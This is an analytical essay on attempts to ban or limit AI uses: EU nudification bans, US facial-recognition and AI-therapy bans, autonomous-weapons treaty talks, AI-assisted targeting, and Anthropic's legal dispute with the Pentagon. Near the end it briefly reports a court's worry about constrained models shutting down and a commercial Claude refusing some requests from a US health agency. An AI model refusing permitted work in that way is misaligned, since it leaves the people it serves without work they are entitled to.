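Regulators have had the power to issue fines under the eight bans since August 2025, but they have apparently not announced any yet. An earlier case suggests that foreign companies may be hard to punish. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used privacy law to fine Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, an American company with a database of faces scraped from the internet, replied that it had no customers or premises in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

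A lack of fines could mean that companies obey the bans or that nobody is checking. Some of the practices were also rare in Europe or already illegal there, so even perfect compliance might not have changed much.

### Intimate images without consent

The EU has since added AI nudification tools to the list. Earlier in 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on X, to make thousands of nude images of others, including children (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported a ban on making such images, said existing European rules for online platforms mainly dealt with how the images spread.

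Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

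Greater accuracy would not answer the objection to these systems, because a more realistic fake does more harm. Lawmakers could also describe the forbidden output precisely. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from its ban cartoonish pictures, medical images and nudes of people nobody can identify. It also excludes changes to the background of an existing intimate picture, unless they expose more of the body. Where national law allows it, developers may test whether their systems can produce child abuse material, since they could hardly check their safeguards otherwise.

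General-purpose image generators are harder to deal with because people mostly use them for harmless things. A company may not sell or offer a system intended for making the forbidden material. It also may not offer any other system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards could include removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it means to produce the material. The Act doesn't count someone who uses AI purely privately as a "deployer", so the ban doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, which is a matter for criminal law.

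The main complaint is that this test is vague. Under the article, safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material. But under the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, safeguards need only match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating it. Suppose people make a million attempts to undress someone with an image generator, and its filters stop 99.9% of them. The system still produces 1,000 images. That is a large reduction, but the people in those images probably wouldn't consider it reliable prevention. The company can't tell from the law whether it could be fined up to 7% of its turnover.

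The vague wording has a reasonable defence. A fixed figure such as 99.9% would soon be out of date, and companies would have little reason to exceed it. The law also has to cover models that anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw copies or watch how people use them, so safeguards that are reasonable for a website may be impossible for these developers. If someone has to modify a model substantially to make it produce the material, the original developer isn't responsible under this test. The Commission could still clarify the test by publishing examples of safeguards that pass and fail.

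Proving consent is another difficulty. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, one critic, Semenzin, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they refused. Under the recitals, systems designed to make intimate images are expected to collect and record consent. This partly addresses the problem, but the recitals don't specify who has to prove consent when an image comes from a general-purpose system.

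The ban is only days old, so there is no enforcement record yet. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Brussels Times reports that Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. These gaps may matter less for the largest companies. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's own AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms and systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The AI Office should therefore supervise Grok, while national authorities will supervise most small "nudifier" apps built on other companies' models.

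### Facial recognition in American cities

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Some police officers got around the bans by asking colleagues elsewhere to run the searches. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. These numbers are small for several years of policing, so the bans probably prevented most searches. But the numbers include only the requests that reporters could find, and officers have little reason to record requests that break the rules.

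Other governments reversed their bans. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the state legislature's approval to use the technology. A year later, it replaced that rule with conditions: the software must reach 98% accuracy in a federal test, and a match alone can't justify an arrest. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in murders. Politico later found that the city's police had made 19 requests in about the first ten months, leading to one arrest. On those figures, the ban had probably left few additional crimes unsolved.

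The new rules in New Orleans didn't work either. They allowed searches only for particular suspects in violent crimes, but a private organisation, Project NOLA, used a network of more than 200 cameras to look for wanted people and send alerts to officers' phones. It did this for about two years before the police chief paused the alerts in 2025. Bans and limited permissions don't work if a private group can do the forbidden search and give police the result.

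No published study appears to measure how the bans affected crime, wrongful arrests or surveillance. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues have instead studied cities whose police adopted facial recognition. Their 2022 study linked adoption to wider racial gaps in arrests. A later study of 268 cities linked it to less violent crime and found no wider racial gap in arrests for violent offences. Both studies compare cities that chose to adopt the technology with cities that didn't, so other differences between the cities could explain the results. The studies also can't show whether withdrawing the technology would reverse its effects.

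### Therapy by chatbot

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they can't let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may still handle scheduling, billing and notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban that year, while Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to tell users that they are not human.

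Some companies complied at once, including Ash, a therapy app that had blocked users in Illinois by September 2025, according to the Associated Press. Others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. The ban covers services that offer therapy, so it has much less effect on general-purpose chatbots that people turn to when they are unhappy. Someone in Illinois who can't open Ash can still describe the same problem to ChatGPT. If many people do this, the ban will have moved them from specialised products to general ones, which could be better or worse for them.

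Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of these laws, and one would be hard to do without knowing what people used instead. There is some evidence of the benefits a ban could prevent. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average, much more than in the comparison group. But that group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations in case of danger.

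Under the Illinois law, a chatbot can't earn approval by doing well in such trials. That suits people who believe therapy requires a human relationship, but a test like Virginia's would suit those who worry mainly about bad advice. Many people who want therapy can't find or afford a therapist, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the legal news service Jurist. This definition covers a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but not one that someone flies by remote control.

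| State or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol, because lawmakers didn't write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind |
| United States | Voluntary norms; its own military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and any talks must also respect states' defence interests |
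| China | Has supported banning fully autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that few would qualify |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest |

Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Many of these states want a treaty to require meaningful human control. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and it caught on partly because people could support it while disagreeing about what it meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. First, the system must respond to the reasons that matter morally to the people in charge, for example by holding fire when a soldier surrenders. Second, at least one person who designs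 or uses the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. A commander who presses "approve" without knowing how the weapon recognises a tank fails the second condition.

The Red Cross has a more practical approach. It aims to keep people in control of a weapon, without requiring them to approve every shot, by limiting its targets, the area and the time. Suppose a drone attacks any radar it finds in ten square kilometres of empty desert over the next half hour. The commander can find out what is there and reasonably foresee what the drone will hit. Nobody could do that if a drone with the same software searched a whole country for a month.

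Opponents of a ban reply that more human control doesn't always mean fewer civilian deaths. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to fire, and waiting for a sailor's approval could kill the crew. A machine might also distinguish tanks from buses better than a frightened soldier. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one against all binding rules, since a treaty could allow defensive systems that fire only at missiles and still ban machines that hunt people.

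The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Decisions there need consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block them. If each state independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a proposal, all of them would agree only 0.99¹²⁸ = 28% of the time. Real states influence one another, but the calculation shows why a large majority may achieve so little. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the central sentence changed during the week:

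1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it.
2. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.
3. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
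5. By 3:30 a.m. both had gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Løvold, who writes a newsletter for an organisation that promotes international law, thinks supporters should pursue a treaty elsewhere.

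Earlier weapons bans give some idea of what either route could achieve. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and left other military lasers lawful. The United States, Russia and China joined, and the ban has largely held. Supporters of a landmine ban gave up on consensus and agreed their own treaty in 1997 without those three countries. It led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left it, citing the threat from Russia. States that feel threatened may be just as unwilling to give up autonomous weapons that their enemies keep.

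### Forty-two targets an hour

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised a question that a ban on autonomous weapons might not settle. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American military used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds.

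A system that suggests targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the UN's definition. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Nobody outside the military knows how much thought went into each approval.

The speed doesn't prove that the approvals were careless. If each target took one person 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, which could be done in a day with 14 people on duty around the clock. Planners may also have checked many targets weeks earlier. But careful reviewers will still miss errors if they rely on the same bad data as the machine, and at the same error rate, more targets mean more mistakes. If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, ten wrong strikes would go ahead in one day.

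One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

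To judge whether people really controlled these strikes, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, what evidence they had besides the system's output, and how recent that evidence was. A treaty could require armies to record this information as well as have a human approve each target.

### When a company sets the limit

A company can rule out a use without waiting for a law or treaty. Anthropic's terms for the American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always excluded using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department accepted these terms when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the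 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

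Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.
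- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

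Although their public statements suggest less agreement, both sides accept that a company may refuse to sell something and that a government may buy from somebody else. Anthropic said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch suppliers. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose any supplier. The courts have to decide whether the government can also shut Anthropic out of other companies' military work.

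The government's best argument is that an officer who relies on a system in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask whether its maker would approve. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, writing for a think tank that usually supports Trump, objects to suppliers of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. The worry about constrained models has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from America's public health agency in 2025. But the military used a different model. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means, so the two exclusions were only promises in a contract.

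Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, companies will have less reason to admit that their products are unsafe for a particular use, which the military would want to know before relying on them.

Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon is largely a question of fact. Its developer knows a lot about how it fails, and independent tests could help settle it. How much surveillance Americans should live under is a question of values, which neither Amodei nor Hegseth has a good claim to decide for everyone else. Hegseth at least answers to an elected president, but allowing "all lawful uses" limits the government only where the law does, and Congress has not said whether the government may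 use AI to combine and search information about millions of people.

Anthropic was entitled to refuse to take part, as a doctor may refuse to perform an operation. But its refusal was not a ban, because it bound only one supplier and the department could give the same work to another company's model.
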